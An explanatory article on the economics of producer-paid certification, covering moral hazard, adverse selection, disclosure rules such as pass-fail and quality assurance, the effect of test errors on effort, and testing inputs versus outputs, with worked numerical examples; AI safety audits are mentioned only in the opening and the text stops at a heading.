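# Certification paid for by the producer: its effect on producer effort and on AI safety audits

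## What is paid certification, and how does it change what a producer does?

In certification, an outside body examines a product, or the firm that makes it, and issues a report that other people can rely on. In paid certification, the producer pays for the examination. Manufacturers of electrical goods pay laboratories to test them, companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, and listed companies pay accountants to audit their books. A safety audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is also paid certification when the developer pays the auditor. The report tells buyers how good the product is. Because the producer knows the report is coming, it also has a reason to make the product better. Economists have modeled both effects, mostly for consumer goods.

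Paid certification dates back to at least 1894, when the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an American insurers' body, set up a bureau that tested electrical devices and fittings for a fee and reported on their safety (Dranove and Jin, 2010, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*). This let makers of good devices set themselves apart from inferior competitors. The bureau grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark is an example of a pass-fail certificate (Xiao, 2024, *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*).

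Buyers also want to know what they are buying, so a certifier could charge them instead of the producer. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compared the two arrangements in a model and found that the certifier earns more by selling to producers. A producer with a good product wants proof of its quality, because buyers infer that a product without proof is worse. Buyers pay for an examination only when they are unsure, so a certifier that sells to them profits from their doubt. Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier is honest, setting aside the risk that a producer bribes it.

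### The parties and the order of moves

The producer of a smoke alarm, for example, designs and builds it and chooses how much effort to put in. Effort here means costly work on quality that buyers cannot see, such as testing every sensor before it leaves the factory. The certifier is a third party that examines the alarm and issues a report. Buyers decide what to pay. The people who suffer if the alarm fails include some of the buyers and, if a fire spreads, neighbours who had no part in the sale.

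The parties act in a fixed order, which Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, set out in their model:

1. The certifier announces its fee and its disclosure rule, which lays down in advance what it will publish for each thing it may find.
2. The producer chooses its effort and bears the cost. More effort makes a good product more likely without guaranteeing one. The producer then learns how the product has turned out.
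3. The producer decides whether to submit the product. If it does, the certifier examines the product and publishes what the rule requires.
4. Buyers see the report, or notice that there is none, and pay what they expect the product to be worth. They discover its true quality only after they have bought it.

The certifier has to announce its rule before the producer decides how much effort to make. If an inspector arrived unannounced at a warehouse of finished alarms, the inspector could separate the working alarms from the duds, but the producer's effort would already have determined how many of each there were. A producer works harder only if it expects to be examined and believes the certifier will keep to its rule.

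The fee is usually flat and paid in advance, as Xiao notes, so the producer owes the same amount whether the product passes or fails. The producer's gain from a good report therefore comes from the price buyers pay. The models assume that buyers compete with one another and so pay the full expected value. If a working alarm is worth 100 to them and they think half of all alarms work, they pay 50.

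### Moral hazard and adverse selection

A shopper can't tell by looking at a smoke alarm whether it will detect smoke. Owning one teaches the buyer little, because most alarms hang on a ceiling for years without a fire. Dranove and Jin review other ways buyers judge quality, including brands and warranties, and find gaps in each. Buyers trust a brand partly because of their own good experiences with it, which accumulate slowly for a product they rarely use. Warranties tend to cover complete failure but not finer differences in quality, and a buyer may discover that a smoke alarm has failed, and claim the refund, only after a fire.

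The shopper's ignorance creates two problems. One is moral hazard, the producer's temptation to save on effort that nobody sees. A firm that stops testing its sensors saves money on every alarm, and it can charge the same price because the alarms look the same as before. Even an honest firm can be tempted once it notices that careful work adds to its costs but not to its revenue.

Adverse selection arises when the producer already knows the quality of the product, or what it costs to make, and the buyer does not. Suppose again that half the alarms on sale work, so buyers pay 50 for any alarm. A firm that spends 60 on each working alarm loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers who understand this expect a smaller share of the remaining firms' alarms to work, so they offer less. The lower price drives out the next most careful firm, and this continues until only duds are left. Akerlof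 (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made this argument with cars as the example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper to the economics prize that Akerlof shared, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

Under moral hazard, the buyer cannot see a choice that the producer has yet to make, while under adverse selection the buyer cannot see a fact about the producer or a product that already exists. The same certificate works against both problems. Once shoppers can tell certified alarms from the rest, the firm that spends 60 on a working alarm can sell it for 100 and has no reason to leave the market. The firm that was about to stop testing its sensors now risks making alarms that fail the examination and sell for nothing. Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal Quality Certification*, says that certification both informs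 consumers and encourages producers to supply better products.

Certification can sort products by quality or change what producers do, and theorists often study one effect without the other. Stahl and Strausz fix the share of good products in advance, so a certificate in their model can sort products but not improve them. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2020) assume that no producer starts out with hidden knowledge of its own quality, and the only purpose of a rating in their model is to change what the producer does.

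Both effects occur in real markets, and researchers have been able to tell them apart on the auction site eBay. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could answer a bad review with a bad review of the buyer, and many buyers kept quiet for fear of it. eBay then barred sellers from leaving negative feedback. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users through the change. They measured its effect with anonymous star ratings, which eBay had introduced a year earlier and left unchanged. Buyers' satisfaction rose significantly, while sellers left the site no faster than before. Because the researchers had tracked the same sellers over time, they concluded that the change worked mainly by leading existing sellers to behave better, which is a reduction in moral hazard. *Reputation and Regulations*, a study of eBay's buyer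 protection programme, reports both effects, with sellers raising their quality and low-quality sellers leaving at a higher rate.

Neither case involved a certifier paid by the seller. The eBay studies are good evidence that sellers respond when buyers have more information, but weaker evidence of how much a producer would respond to a report it paid for.

### Example A: effort with and without a certificate

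Example A isolates the effect on effort, using the structure of Pollrich and Wagner's model with simple numbers. A producer makes one product and chooses how much effort, e, to put into it, from 0 to 1. The product turns out good with probability e, and the effort costs the producer 100e². Raising e therefore costs more the higher it already is. Going from 0 to 0.1 costs 1, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 17. Buyers value a good product at 100 and a bad one at 0.

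Start with no certificate. Buyers cannot tell a good product from a bad one, so they pay a single price p, whatever the producer has done. The producer's profit is

p − 100e²

and every bit of effort lowers it. The producer chooses e = 0. Buyers can follow the same reasoning, so they expect a bad product and pay nothing. Pollrich and Wagner prove the general version of this result: without certification the producer makes no effort, and both quality and price fall to the bottom.

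A promise from the producer would not help. Suppose it announced e = 0.5 and buyers believed it and paid 50. The producer would keep 25 if it spent the promised 25 on effort, but all 50 if it broke its word and spent nothing. Buyers who know this do not believe the promise, even from a producer that wanted to make it in good faith.

Now add a perfect certificate. The certifier charges nothing, never makes a mistake and publishes what it finds. A good product sells for 100 and a bad one for 0, so the producer expects to earn

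100e − 100e²

At effort e, the producer's total cost is 100e², so an extra unit of effort costs 200e and brings in an expected 100. Profit is highest where these are equal, at e = 0.5. At that level, the producer spends 25 and expects to receive 50, for an expected profit of 25.

| Effort e | Cost of effort | Expected value to buyers | Producer's profit with a perfect certificate | Producer's profit if buyers paid 50 on trust |
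|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 25 | 18.75 | 43.75 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 56.25 | 75 | 18.75 | −6.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −50 |

An effort of 0.5 is also the efficient effort, the level at which a little more effort would cost as much as it is worth to everyone affected. Total surplus, the expected value of the product minus the cost of effort, reaches its maximum of 25 there. Half of all products still turn out bad. The producer could prevent that by choosing e = 1, but it would spend 100 to create a value of 100, leaving no surplus.

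The producer keeps the whole surplus, 25 on average, because buyers pay exactly what the product is worth to them. With a good product it takes in 100 and keeps 75 after the cost of its effort. With a bad one it takes in nothing and loses 25, although it worked just as hard. The certifier examines the product but never observes the effort, so buyers pay for the result, including any part due to luck.

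The number that drives the producer's choice is the price premium, the difference between what buyers pay after a good report and what they pay after a bad one. Write D for the premium and L for the price after a bad report. The producer then expects to earn

L + eD − 100e²

and its best choice is e = D/200. The low price L has dropped out. A producer that could count on 40 for a bad product and 140 for a good one would choose the same effort as one that expects 0 and 100, since the premium is 100 in both cases. Halve the premium to 50 and effort falls to 0.25. Without a certificate the premium is zero, and so is the effort. Research on eBay suggests that such premiums exist outside the models: Klein and colleagues report a general finding that sellers with better ratings are more likely to sell their goods and get higher prices for them.

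The result still holds if certification is voluntary. If a good product always earns a certificate and the certificate is free, every producer with a good product will get one. Buyers can then infer that a product without a certificate is bad, and pay 0 for it. Stahl and Strausz also stress that a missing certificate is informative when the producer decides whether to seek one.

All of the gain in Example A comes from changed effort. Suppose something else, such as a law enforced by factory inspectors, fixed effort at 0.5. Buyers would then pay 50 for an unlabelled product. With certification, they would pay 100 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 50. The surplus would be 25 either way. Sorting good products from bad adds value in a market like Akerlof's, where good producers would otherwise leave. In Example A, it adds value only because the producer expects it and so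 raises effort from 0 to 0.5.

The result is this simple because of four assumptions. The first is that the test is accurate, so good products always pass and bad ones always fail. The second is that the certifier is honest and doesn't take money for false reports. The third is that there is no fee. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) study a profit-seeking certifier and find that quality is higher than it would be without certification, but lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. The fourth is that buyers bear all the consequences of a bad product, so what they will pay for a good one equals its value to everyone. This can easily fail. A faulty smoke alarm, for example, also endangers the neighbours. Saeedi and Shourideh allow for this by letting an action's value to society exceed what the market pays for it.

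The questions that follow drop these assumptions one at a time. Example A also has only two levels of quality, so buyers learn the same thing whether the certifier publishes everything it finds or only a pass or a fail. Most products vary in quality by degrees, so the certifier has to decide how much of what it finds to reveal, and that decision comes before any of these questions.

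## How much should a certificate reveal if the aim is better products?

A certifier that wants producers to make better products can sometimes achieve this by telling buyers less than it knows. This holds even if the certifier is honest, charges nothing and measures quality exactly, as a government agency or a charity might. Full disclosure does reward effort, because a producer earns a higher price for every improvement, however small. Under a pass-fail rule, a producer that has reached the standard gains nothing from further work.

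### Example B: full disclosure and a pass-fail rule

In Example B, a producer chooses the quality of its product, q, and pays θq²/2 for it, where θ measures how expensive quality is for that producer. Unlike in Example A, luck plays no part, so the producer gets exactly the quality it pays for. Half of all producers have θ = 1 and half have θ = 2, so a high-cost producer pays twice as much as a low-cost one for the same quality. Each producer knows its own θ, but the certifier and the buyers know only that the two values are equally likely. A product of quality q is worth q to buyers, who pay what they expect it to be worth.

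Under full disclosure, the producer sells at a price of q and earns

q − θq²/2

An extra unit of quality raises the price by 1 and the cost by θq, so the producer raises quality until θq = 1. The low-cost producer chooses a quality of 1 and the high-cost producer chooses 0.5, so mean quality is 0.75. Their profits are 0.5 and 0.25. As in Example A, the producer keeps the whole surplus, which averages 0.375.

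If the certifier now publishes only whether quality has reached 1, a producer that is going to fail saves money by spending nothing, so buyers expect a failed product to be worthless and pay 0 for it. No producer has a reason to exceed the standard, so buyers pay 1 for a pass. The low-cost producer spends 0.5, sells for 1 and keeps 0.5, as before. The high-cost producer has to spend 1 to earn 1, so it breaks even, and the example assumes that it then chooses to pass. (A standard slightly below 1 would give it a small profit, and so a reason to pass.) Both producers now reach a quality of 1, so mean quality rises from 0.75 to 1, while mean surplus falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

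The high-cost producer improves its product because it can no longer earn anything by stopping at a quality of 0.5. Under full disclosure, going from 0.5 to 1 would raise its price by 0.5 and its costs by 0.75, so it stays at 0.5. Under the pass-fail rule, a product of quality 0.5 sells for nothing, so the same improvement raises the price by 1, which is more than the added cost. The certifier withholds information only about failing products, which nobody ends up making, so buyers still know that every product they are offered has a quality of exactly 1.

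The certifier can also combine the two rules. Under quality assurance, it publishes the exact quality of every product that reaches the standard and certifies nothing below it. If the standard is 0.8, for example, the high-cost producer raises its quality from 0.5 to 0.8 to get a certificate. The low-cost producer would stop at 0.8 if the certifier published only a pass, but it goes on to 1 because the certifier publishes its exact quality.

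| Rule | Quality, low-cost producer | Quality, high-cost producer | Mean quality | Mean surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Pass-fail, standard 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Quality assurance, standard 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Pass-fail or quality assurance, standard 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

At a standard of 1, the two rules give the same result. The low-cost producer would choose 1 anyway, so nobody makes a product good enough for the extra detail to matter.

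### Better products or a larger surplus

The high-cost producer pays for the improvement in Example B. It spends 0.75 more to make a product worth 0.5 more, and its profit falls from 0.25 to zero. Full disclosure gives the largest surplus because each producer then chooses its efficient effort, which is lower for a producer with high costs. A rule that pushes both producers to the same quality does not allow for this difference.

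A certifier therefore needs some reason to prefer better products to a larger surplus. Buyers in the example don't give it one, since they pay full value for whatever they get and are no better off with a product of quality 1 than with one of 0.5. Xiao suggests that a regulator or a non-profit certifier might care about consumer welfare in markets where buyers keep some of the gain, or about benefits to other people. His examples include restaurant hygiene ratings and energy-efficiency labels. If each unit of quality in Example B were worth more than 0.5 to outsiders, the pass-fail rule would produce a larger total surplus than full disclosure, even after the high-cost producer's loss.

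Many certifiers will have aims in between. Xiao models a certifier that counts some fraction of the producers' costs against the quality they achieve. Under the conditions he studies, the best rule is always quality assurance, and the best standard falls as the fraction rises. If we apply the same idea to Example B, a certifier using quality assurance should set the standard at 1 if it counts half of the costs or less, at 0.75 if it counts two-thirds of them, and at 0.5 if it counts them in full. The high-cost producer would reach 0.5 without any standard, so in that last case the certifier might as well disclose everything.

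### Why certification resembles delegation

Example B compares a few rules and two kinds of producer. Zapechelnyuk searched a much larger set of rules for the one that raises quality most, and found that simple systems such as quality assurance and pass-fail are optimal under standard assumptions. Xiao restates the model and the result in terms of ability, which is the inverse of θ in Example B. The low-cost producer in that example has an ability of 1, and the high-cost producer has an ability of 0.5. In the restated model, ability can take any value within a range. Each producer knows its own ability, and everyone else knows only how common each ability is.

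The parties move in the order set out earlier, starting with the certifier's public commitment to a rule. The certifier can't pay a bonus for good products or vary its fee with the result. Xiao points out that if it could, those payments could provide the incentive and the design of the rule would no longer matter. The certifier also has no motive to break its commitment in this model, because the producer has already made the product by the time the certifier reports, and a false report would not improve it. A certifier that cared about the product's price could be tempted to report falsely.

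The result covers all fixed rules, which always give the same report for the same quality. A fixed rule might publish letter grades or star ratings, or exact scores for some products and broad categories for others. In Xiao's account, Zapechelnyuk proved that quality assurance is the best fixed rule if abilities are single-peaked, which means that one level of ability is the most common and producers become scarcer on either side of it. A pass-fail rule does equally well if the range of abilities is also narrow enough that the least able producer can break even at the quality the most able would choose under full disclosure. Example B just meets this second condition, since the high-cost producer breaks even at 1 and the low-cost producer would choose 1 under full disclosure.

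Zapechelnyuk reached this result by treating certification as a delegation problem, in which someone in charge lets a better-informed person decide but limits the options. For example, a head office may let a branch manager choose the size of a new shop because the manager knows the local customers. The head office can't order the right size because it doesn't know what that is, but it can rule out the smallest sizes if it thinks the manager is too cautious. Xiao traces problems of this kind to a 1984 paper by Holmström.

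Certification under a fixed rule works the same way, even though the certifier controls only a report and the producer's reward depends on how buyers interpret it. Suppose several qualities earn the same report. A producer aiming for that report will choose the lowest of them, since the others cost more and sell for the same price. Buyers know this, so they can work out the quality from the report and, whatever the rule, pay a price equal to it. A rule can therefore affect the producer only by making some qualities pointless to choose, just as the head office affects the manager only by ruling out some sizes.

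The certifier must therefore choose a menu of qualities. Full disclosure leaves every quality on the menu. A pass-fail rule with the standard at 1 leaves only 0 and 1, and quality assurance with the same standard leaves 0 and everything from 1 upwards. Zero is on every menu because a producer can always spend nothing and go without a certificate. This limits what the certifier can demand, since a producer will not accept a loss to stay in the market.

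Thinking in menus lets us check every fixed rule in Example B at once. The high-cost producer never goes above 1, because beyond that its costs exceed the price. Suppose it chooses quality x. The low-cost producer could also choose x, so it accepts a higher quality only if that is at least as profitable. Its profit, q − q²/2, peaks at 1 and falls equally on both sides, so it will go no higher than 2 − x. The two qualities therefore add up to at most 2, and no fixed rule can raise the mean above 1.

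The pass-fail rule with a standard of 1 reaches this limit, but so do other rules. The certifier could award a silver label from 0.5 and a gold label from 1.5. The high-cost producer would take silver and keep a profit of 0.25. The low-cost producer would earn 0.375 with either label, and if it chooses gold, mean quality is again 1. Mean surplus is 0.3125, compared with 0.25 under the pass-fail rule, because the two labels achieve the same mean quality at a lower cost. Zapechelnyuk's result guarantees that a simple rule will do as well as any other fixed rule for quality when abilities are single-peaked, but not that it will do so at the lowest cost.

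### Why the common abilities matter

Xiao explains why the distribution of abilities matters by removing a small range of qualities from the menu. With the costs of Example B, each producer chooses a quality equal to their ability under full disclosure. If the certifier instead gives the same report to all qualities from 0.7 up to, but not including, 0.9, nobody will choose a quality between those two values. Producers with abilities from 0.7 to 0.8 drop back to 0.7, and those from 0.8 to 0.9 move up to 0.9. If abilities are evenly spread, the average loss in the lower group and the average gain in the upper group are both 0.05. The change raises mean quality only if more producers are in the upper group.

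A gap in the menu is therefore useful where producers become more common as ability rises, and harmful where they become scarcer. If producers become more common up to a single peak in ability and scarcer after it, the certifier wants one gap at the bottom, between zero and the standard, and an open menu above it. This scheme is quality assurance. Xiao shows that if a single ability within the range is the most common, producers with that ability should be among those that just meet the best standard.

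Where weak producers are the most common and able ones are rare, the best standard is the highest that the weakest producer can still meet. It raises quality among producers near the bottom without driving anyone out, and the most able still earn a higher price for higher quality. Where able producers are the most common, the certifier should set a standard above what even the most able would choose under full disclosure. Nobody will exceed that standard, so a pass-fail rule works as well as quality assurance. This second finding, Xiao's extension of the earlier result, holds however wide the range of abilities is.

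### What happens if the standard is too high

In Example B, the high-cost producer makes no profit at a standard of 1, so the certifier has no margin for setting the standard too high. At a standard of 1.01, the high-cost producer would have to spend about 1.02 to earn 1.01, so it makes a worthless product instead. The low-cost producer moves up to 1.01, but mean quality falls from 1 to 0.505, well below the 0.75 that full disclosure would have achieved. A standard of 0.99 would have lowered mean quality by only 0.01.

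When the high-cost producer gives up, mean surplus stays at about 0.25 because that producer was only breaking even. A certifier that monitored only surplus would see almost no change, even though half of all products had become worthless.

The same thing can happen if the certifier sets the right standard for the costs it expects but the actual costs are slightly higher. A producer with θ = 2.1 would have to spend 1.05 to reach a standard of 1, so it would also give up. Lowering the standard to 0.95 would keep it in the market, and this sacrifices less quality under quality assurance than under a pass-fail rule. With a standard of 0.95, both producers stop at 0.95 under pass-fail, while under quality assurance the low-cost producer still goes on to 1.

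Part of this fragility comes from having only two kinds of producer, which puts half the market at the same break-even point. If abilities are instead evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, a pass-fail standard of 1 again gives a mean quality of 1. At 1.01, only the weakest 1 percent of producers give up, and mean quality is 0.9999. At 1.1, a tenth of them give up and the mean is 0.99. Small mistakes now lower mean quality only slightly, but large ones still lower it a lot. At a standard of 1.5, half of the producers give up and the mean is 0.75, the same as under full disclosure. The harm from setting the standard slightly too high therefore depends on how many producers are close to giving up.

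A certifier interested only in quality may want some producers to give up. In Example B, it could set the standard at 2, where the low-cost producer breaks even and the high-cost one makes nothing of value. Mean quality is 1, the same as with a standard of 1, but the surplus falls to zero. If 60 percent of producers had low costs, a standard of 2 would raise mean quality to 1.2, higher than with a standard of 1. In one of Xiao's examples, ability runs from near zero to 1, and the number of producers at each level is proportional to ability. The best standard is about 1.15. Roughly a third of producers fail to reach it, yet mean quality is 0.77, compared with 0.67 under full disclosure.

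Mean quality is a poor aim in such cases if the worthless products stay on sale. An average quality of 1 could describe a market where every smoke alarm is adequate, or one where half are superb and half do nothing. Under the model, these markets are equally good. A certifier that could keep failed products off the market would avoid that danger, but buyers would have fewer products to choose from.

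### Where simple rules stop being the best

Zapechelnyuk compared only fixed rules. Xiao also considered rules that leave part of the report to chance. For example, the certifier might give a seal to every product that meets the standard and publish the exact quality of only some of them, chosen at random. Buyers who see a seal without details pay a price based on the average quality of such products. A producer that barely meets the standard will sometimes receive this higher price, so it is willing to meet a higher standard.

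In one of Xiao's examples, abilities run from 0.01 to 1 and the weakest producers are the most common. The best fixed rule is quality assurance with a standard of 0.02. The best random rule almost doubles the standard, to about 0.038. A product with a seal but no details sells for about 0.24, and the weakest producer receives about 0.07 on average for a product worth 0.038. The certifier is most likely to publish exact quality near the bottom and at the top, and least likely in between. This gives weak producers a reason to improve, since a slightly better product has a better chance of passing for an average one, and gives able producers a reason to improve so that buyers see how good their products are.

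Buyers pay the right price on average, so any extra reward for weak producers comes at the expense of other producers. Random disclosure strengthens incentives at both ends of the ability range and weakens them in the middle, so it helps only when producers of middling ability are scarce compared with both weak and able ones. In the example, the gain is only 0.37 percent of mean quality, although Xiao constructed another case in which it is about 10.7 percent. In Example B, random disclosure can't raise mean quality above 1. Buyers underpay for the low-cost producer's product by whatever they overpay for the high-cost producer's, which gives the low-cost producer more reason to choose the lower quality too.

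For many common distributions of ability, a fixed rule is still the best even when random rules are available. Xiao proves this for single-peaked distributions in which, above the peak, a 1 percent rise in ability reduces the number of producers by a percentage that stays the same or grows as ability rises. Several standard distributions meet this condition, including the lognormal. He also shows that offering producers a choice between easier and harder tests gains nothing, since a single well-designed rule can achieve anything that such a choice could.

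All of these results assume that producers control quality exactly. Xiao notes that the delegation argument fails if effort makes a good product more likely but not certain, as in Example A. A careful producer would then sometimes exceed the standard by luck. Products with the same certificate would differ in quality, and buyers would pay a price equal to their average quality. Because the price would no longer equal each product's own quality, the certifier could no longer treat its rule as a menu of qualities. Errors in the certifier's measurements cause a similar problem.

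Full disclosure may also lose its advantage in surplus if effort doesn't improve the product. In *Labels*, Whitmeyer (2026) studied a model in which quality is fixed and people spend money or time only to earn a label that sets them apart from those below. Certifying every difference exactly is then wasteful. If the certifier merges a small group at the bottom into one free default label, buyers lose very little information, because the group's members are almost alike. Each label has to require enough spending to deter people from the level below, so merging the lowest levels reduces what everyone above them must spend. In Example B, full disclosure maximises the surplus because all the producer's spending goes into the product. If preparing for an examination consists mostly of paperwork, Whitmeyer's model is the better guide, and publishing less may save money without making any product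 worse.

Pass-fail certificates are common, and Xiao suggests that his results may help explain why. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, offers another possible explanation. It takes quality as given and assumes that certification is costly for the producer. A moderately good producer may not apply if the certifier will publish its exact score, but may apply if a pass would group it with better producers. Coarser grades can therefore leave buyers better informed overall, because more producers take part. A similar rule can also be best when the reward is not a market price. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, by Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), considers an authority that hands out identical places or goods to applicants, who can first invest in improving themselves. A pass-fail cut-off is optimal for the authority, even though selecting applicants partly at random would encourage more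 investment, especially among the strongest.

Sellers may also prefer pass-fail tests for reasons unrelated to improving products. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) modeled sellers who don't yet know the quality of their goods and can choose how to have them tested. They concluded that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. In their model, a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard, which would give buyers better information and reduce spending on tests. The popularity of pass-fail certificates is therefore weak evidence that anyone designed them to improve products, and a standard that sellers choose may well be too low.

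## What should be tested, and what do errors in the test do to effort?

The perfect certificate in Example A raised the producer's effort from 0 to 0.5. Real tests sometimes pass bad products and fail good ones, and fairly small error rates can undo most of that gain. The loss depends on which mistakes the test makes and on whether the certifier tests the finished product or the work that went into it.

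### Example A with an unreliable test

Suppose a good product passes with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The certifier is still honest and free, and it tests every product. A producer that makes effort e passes with probability

0.9e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.2 + 0.7e

As before, L is the price after a bad report and D is the price premium, so the producer expects to earn

L + (0.2 + 0.7e)D − 100e²

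An extra unit of effort costs 200e and brings in 0.7D, so the producer's best choice satisfies

0.7 × (price after a pass − price after a fail) = 200e

With a perfect test, the premium was always 100 because a pass proved that the product was good. Now buyers have to work out how likely a passing product is to be good, and the answer depends on how much effort they think the producer made. If they expect effort e, they pay

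100 × 0.9e / (0.2 + 0.7e) after a pass, and

100 × 0.1e / (0.8 − 0.7e) after a fail.

In equilibrium the buyers' expectation is correct, so the same e appears in the prices and in the producer's choice. The condition has two solutions, e = 0 and e = 1/7 (about 0.14). When e = 1/7, the test passes 30 percent of products, and three in seven of those are good. Buyers pay about 43 after a pass and 2 after a fail. The total surplus is about 12, less than half of the 25 with a perfect test.

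Part of the fall in effort comes directly from the errors, because turning a bad product into a good one now raises the chance of passing by only 0.7. If the premium had stayed at 100, effort would have fallen to 0.35. The rest of the fall comes from a smaller premium. Buyers who expect an effort of 0.35 realise that some passing products are bad, so they pay only about 64 more for a pass than for a fail. At that premium the producer chooses an effort of 0.23. Buyers who expect 0.23 pay a still smaller premium, and effort keeps falling until it settles at 0.14.

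At e = 0, buyers treat every pass as a mistake and pay nothing for it, so the producer has no reason to try. This outcome is unstable here because if buyers expected an effort of 0.05, the producer would respond with slightly more, and effort would climb to 0.14. But if bad products passed with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, zero effort would be the only solution and the certificate would be useless, even though good products would be three times as likely as bad ones to pass.

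| Test | Good product passes | Bad product passes | Highest equilibrium effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Fails some good products | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 23 |
| Passes some bad products | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 18.8 |
| Makes both mistakes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 12.2 |
| Same test, two passes out of two required | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 21.6 |
| Same test, one retake allowed | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

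False passes do more damage in this example than false fails. If the test fails a fifth of good products but never passes a bad one, a certificate still proves quality, and a certified product sells for 100. If the test instead passes a fifth of bad products, buyers pay less for every certified product because it might be bad.

A strict rule can therefore make up for an unreliable test. Requiring two passes more than doubles effort, although 19 percent of good products fail. Effort collapses if a retake is allowed, because more than a third of bad products then pass, along with almost every good one. Both calculations assume that the errors in the two tests are independent. A second test does not help if a flaw in the test lets the same bad product through every time.

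### What to publish when results are partly luck

If a certifier tests each product twice and publishes the number of passes, instead of only whether the product passed both times, effort is about 0.33, slightly higher than the 0.32 in the table. Hiding detail therefore lowers effort here, although it raised quality in Example B, where no producer ended up with a failing product. When results are partly luck, every result occurs some of the time, and buyers price a group of results at the average value of the products in it, so merging results can only narrow the gaps between prices.

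Saeedi and Shourideh study the general problem. In their model, effort affects both the product's value to buyers and a noisy indicator, such as a test score, that only the certifier sees. Write p(y) for the price the producer can expect if the indicator turns out to be y. The producer then raises its effort until the cost of a little more equals

the sum, over all y, of p(y) × the change in the probability of y that a little more effort causes.

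A good rule attaches high prices to the results that effort makes more likely and low prices to those it makes less likely.

To find the rule that produces the most effort, Saeedi and Shourideh rank the possible results from worst to best. For each percentile, they calculate how much a little more effort raises the producer's chance of scoring above it. Plotted against the percentile, these numbers form a curve that starts and ends at zero. They draw the curve's concave envelope, which follows the curve like a string stretched tightly over the top. The certifier should publish the exact result where the string touches the curve, and give a single grade to all the results in each range where the string passes over a dip.

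If the curve has no dips, full disclosure is best. The curve has no dips under a common assumption called the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that a higher result is stronger evidence of effort. Example A with two tests satisfies it, since two passes are better evidence of effort than one, and one is better than none.

The assumption fails when effort also changes how risky the outcome is. Ambitious research can produce breakthroughs or expensive failures, so a terrible result may be a sign that the producer tried hard. The certifier should then merge the poor results into one grade and publish the good ones exactly. In one of Saeedi and Shourideh's examples, the indicator follows a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation both equal the producer's effort. Under full disclosure the producer chooses an effort of 1. If the certifier merges the worst 56 percent of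 results, effort rises to about 1.22.

Maintenance is the opposite case. Careful maintenance makes outcomes more consistent, so an exceptionally good result has little to do with effort, while a breakdown suggests neglect. The certifier should therefore merge the top results and publish the poor ones exactly. Saeedi and Shourideh suggest that this difference may help explain why the delivery services Shipt and Instacart forgive some low ratings, while top ratings on Airbnb are bunched together. To choose a rule, a certifier needs to know both how noisy its test is and whether harder work makes the results more or less spread out.

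### Testing the product or the work behind it

A certifier can also reduce the role of luck by testing inputs (what the producer does) instead of outputs (how the product turns out). Both approaches are common. The ENERGY STAR label certifies that an appliance's measured energy use is low enough, while the ISO 9001 standard covers documented procedures, staff training and internal audits. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, ask which approach leads to better products. Their model leaves out luck, so it isolates a different reason for testing inputs. Producers differ in how much quality they get from a given input. The certifier can observe both input and quality, and wants quality to be as high as possible. Buyers care only about quality.

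Even so, a test of quality alone is never the best choice in their model, because able producers can "coast on their talent". With the costs of Example B, the low-cost producer spends only 0.5 to meet a quality standard of 1, while the high-cost producer spends 1. If the certifier also requires every producer to spend at least 1, nothing changes for the high-cost producer, but the low-cost producer has to double its spending, which raises its quality to about 1.41. Every certified product still has a quality of at least 1, so buyers pay at least 1 for it and neither producer loses money by passing. Mean quality rises to 1.21, above the limit of 1 for any fixed rule that depends on quality alone.

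Camboni and Carnehl use the same argument against every pass-fail test of output. The certifier can find out how much input the least able passing producer uses and require that much from everyone. Nobody drops out, and the more able producers, whose extra input improves quality the most, have to do more.

If the certifier can count on buyers to expect both producers to take part, it should test inputs alone. In Example B, it could require spending of 1.46 and ignore quality. The two producers would make products of quality 1.71 and 1.21, and buyers would pay the average of 1.46, just enough to cover the cost. But if buyers suspected that only high-cost producers apply, they would offer 1.21. Nobody would apply at that price, so buyers would never see evidence that they were wrong.

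To rule this out, the certifier can use what Camboni and Carnehl call a step test. A producer passes if its quality reaches a high standard, or if it reaches a lower standard and the producer has also spent a required amount. With the costs of Example B, the best step test sets the high standard at about 1.52, the lower one at 1.16 and the required spending at 1.34. The low-cost producer passes by the first route and the high-cost producer by the second. Since every certified product has a quality of at least 1.16, even suspicious buyers will pay at least that much. This price covers the low-cost producer's costs, so that producer applies for certification. Its better product raises the price enough that the high-cost producer applies too.

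| Requirement | Quality, low-cost producer | Quality, high-cost producer | Mean quality | Mean surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Quality of 1 and spending of 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| Spending of 1.46, with confident buyers | 1.71 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Step test | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 0.09 |

Product quality again rises while surplus falls. The argument also assumes that a producer can hide evidence of its inputs but can't fake it, and that the inputs improve the product. If a certifier counts training sessions, for example, the producer will hold them whether or not anyone learns from them.

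### eBay's switch from outputs to inputs

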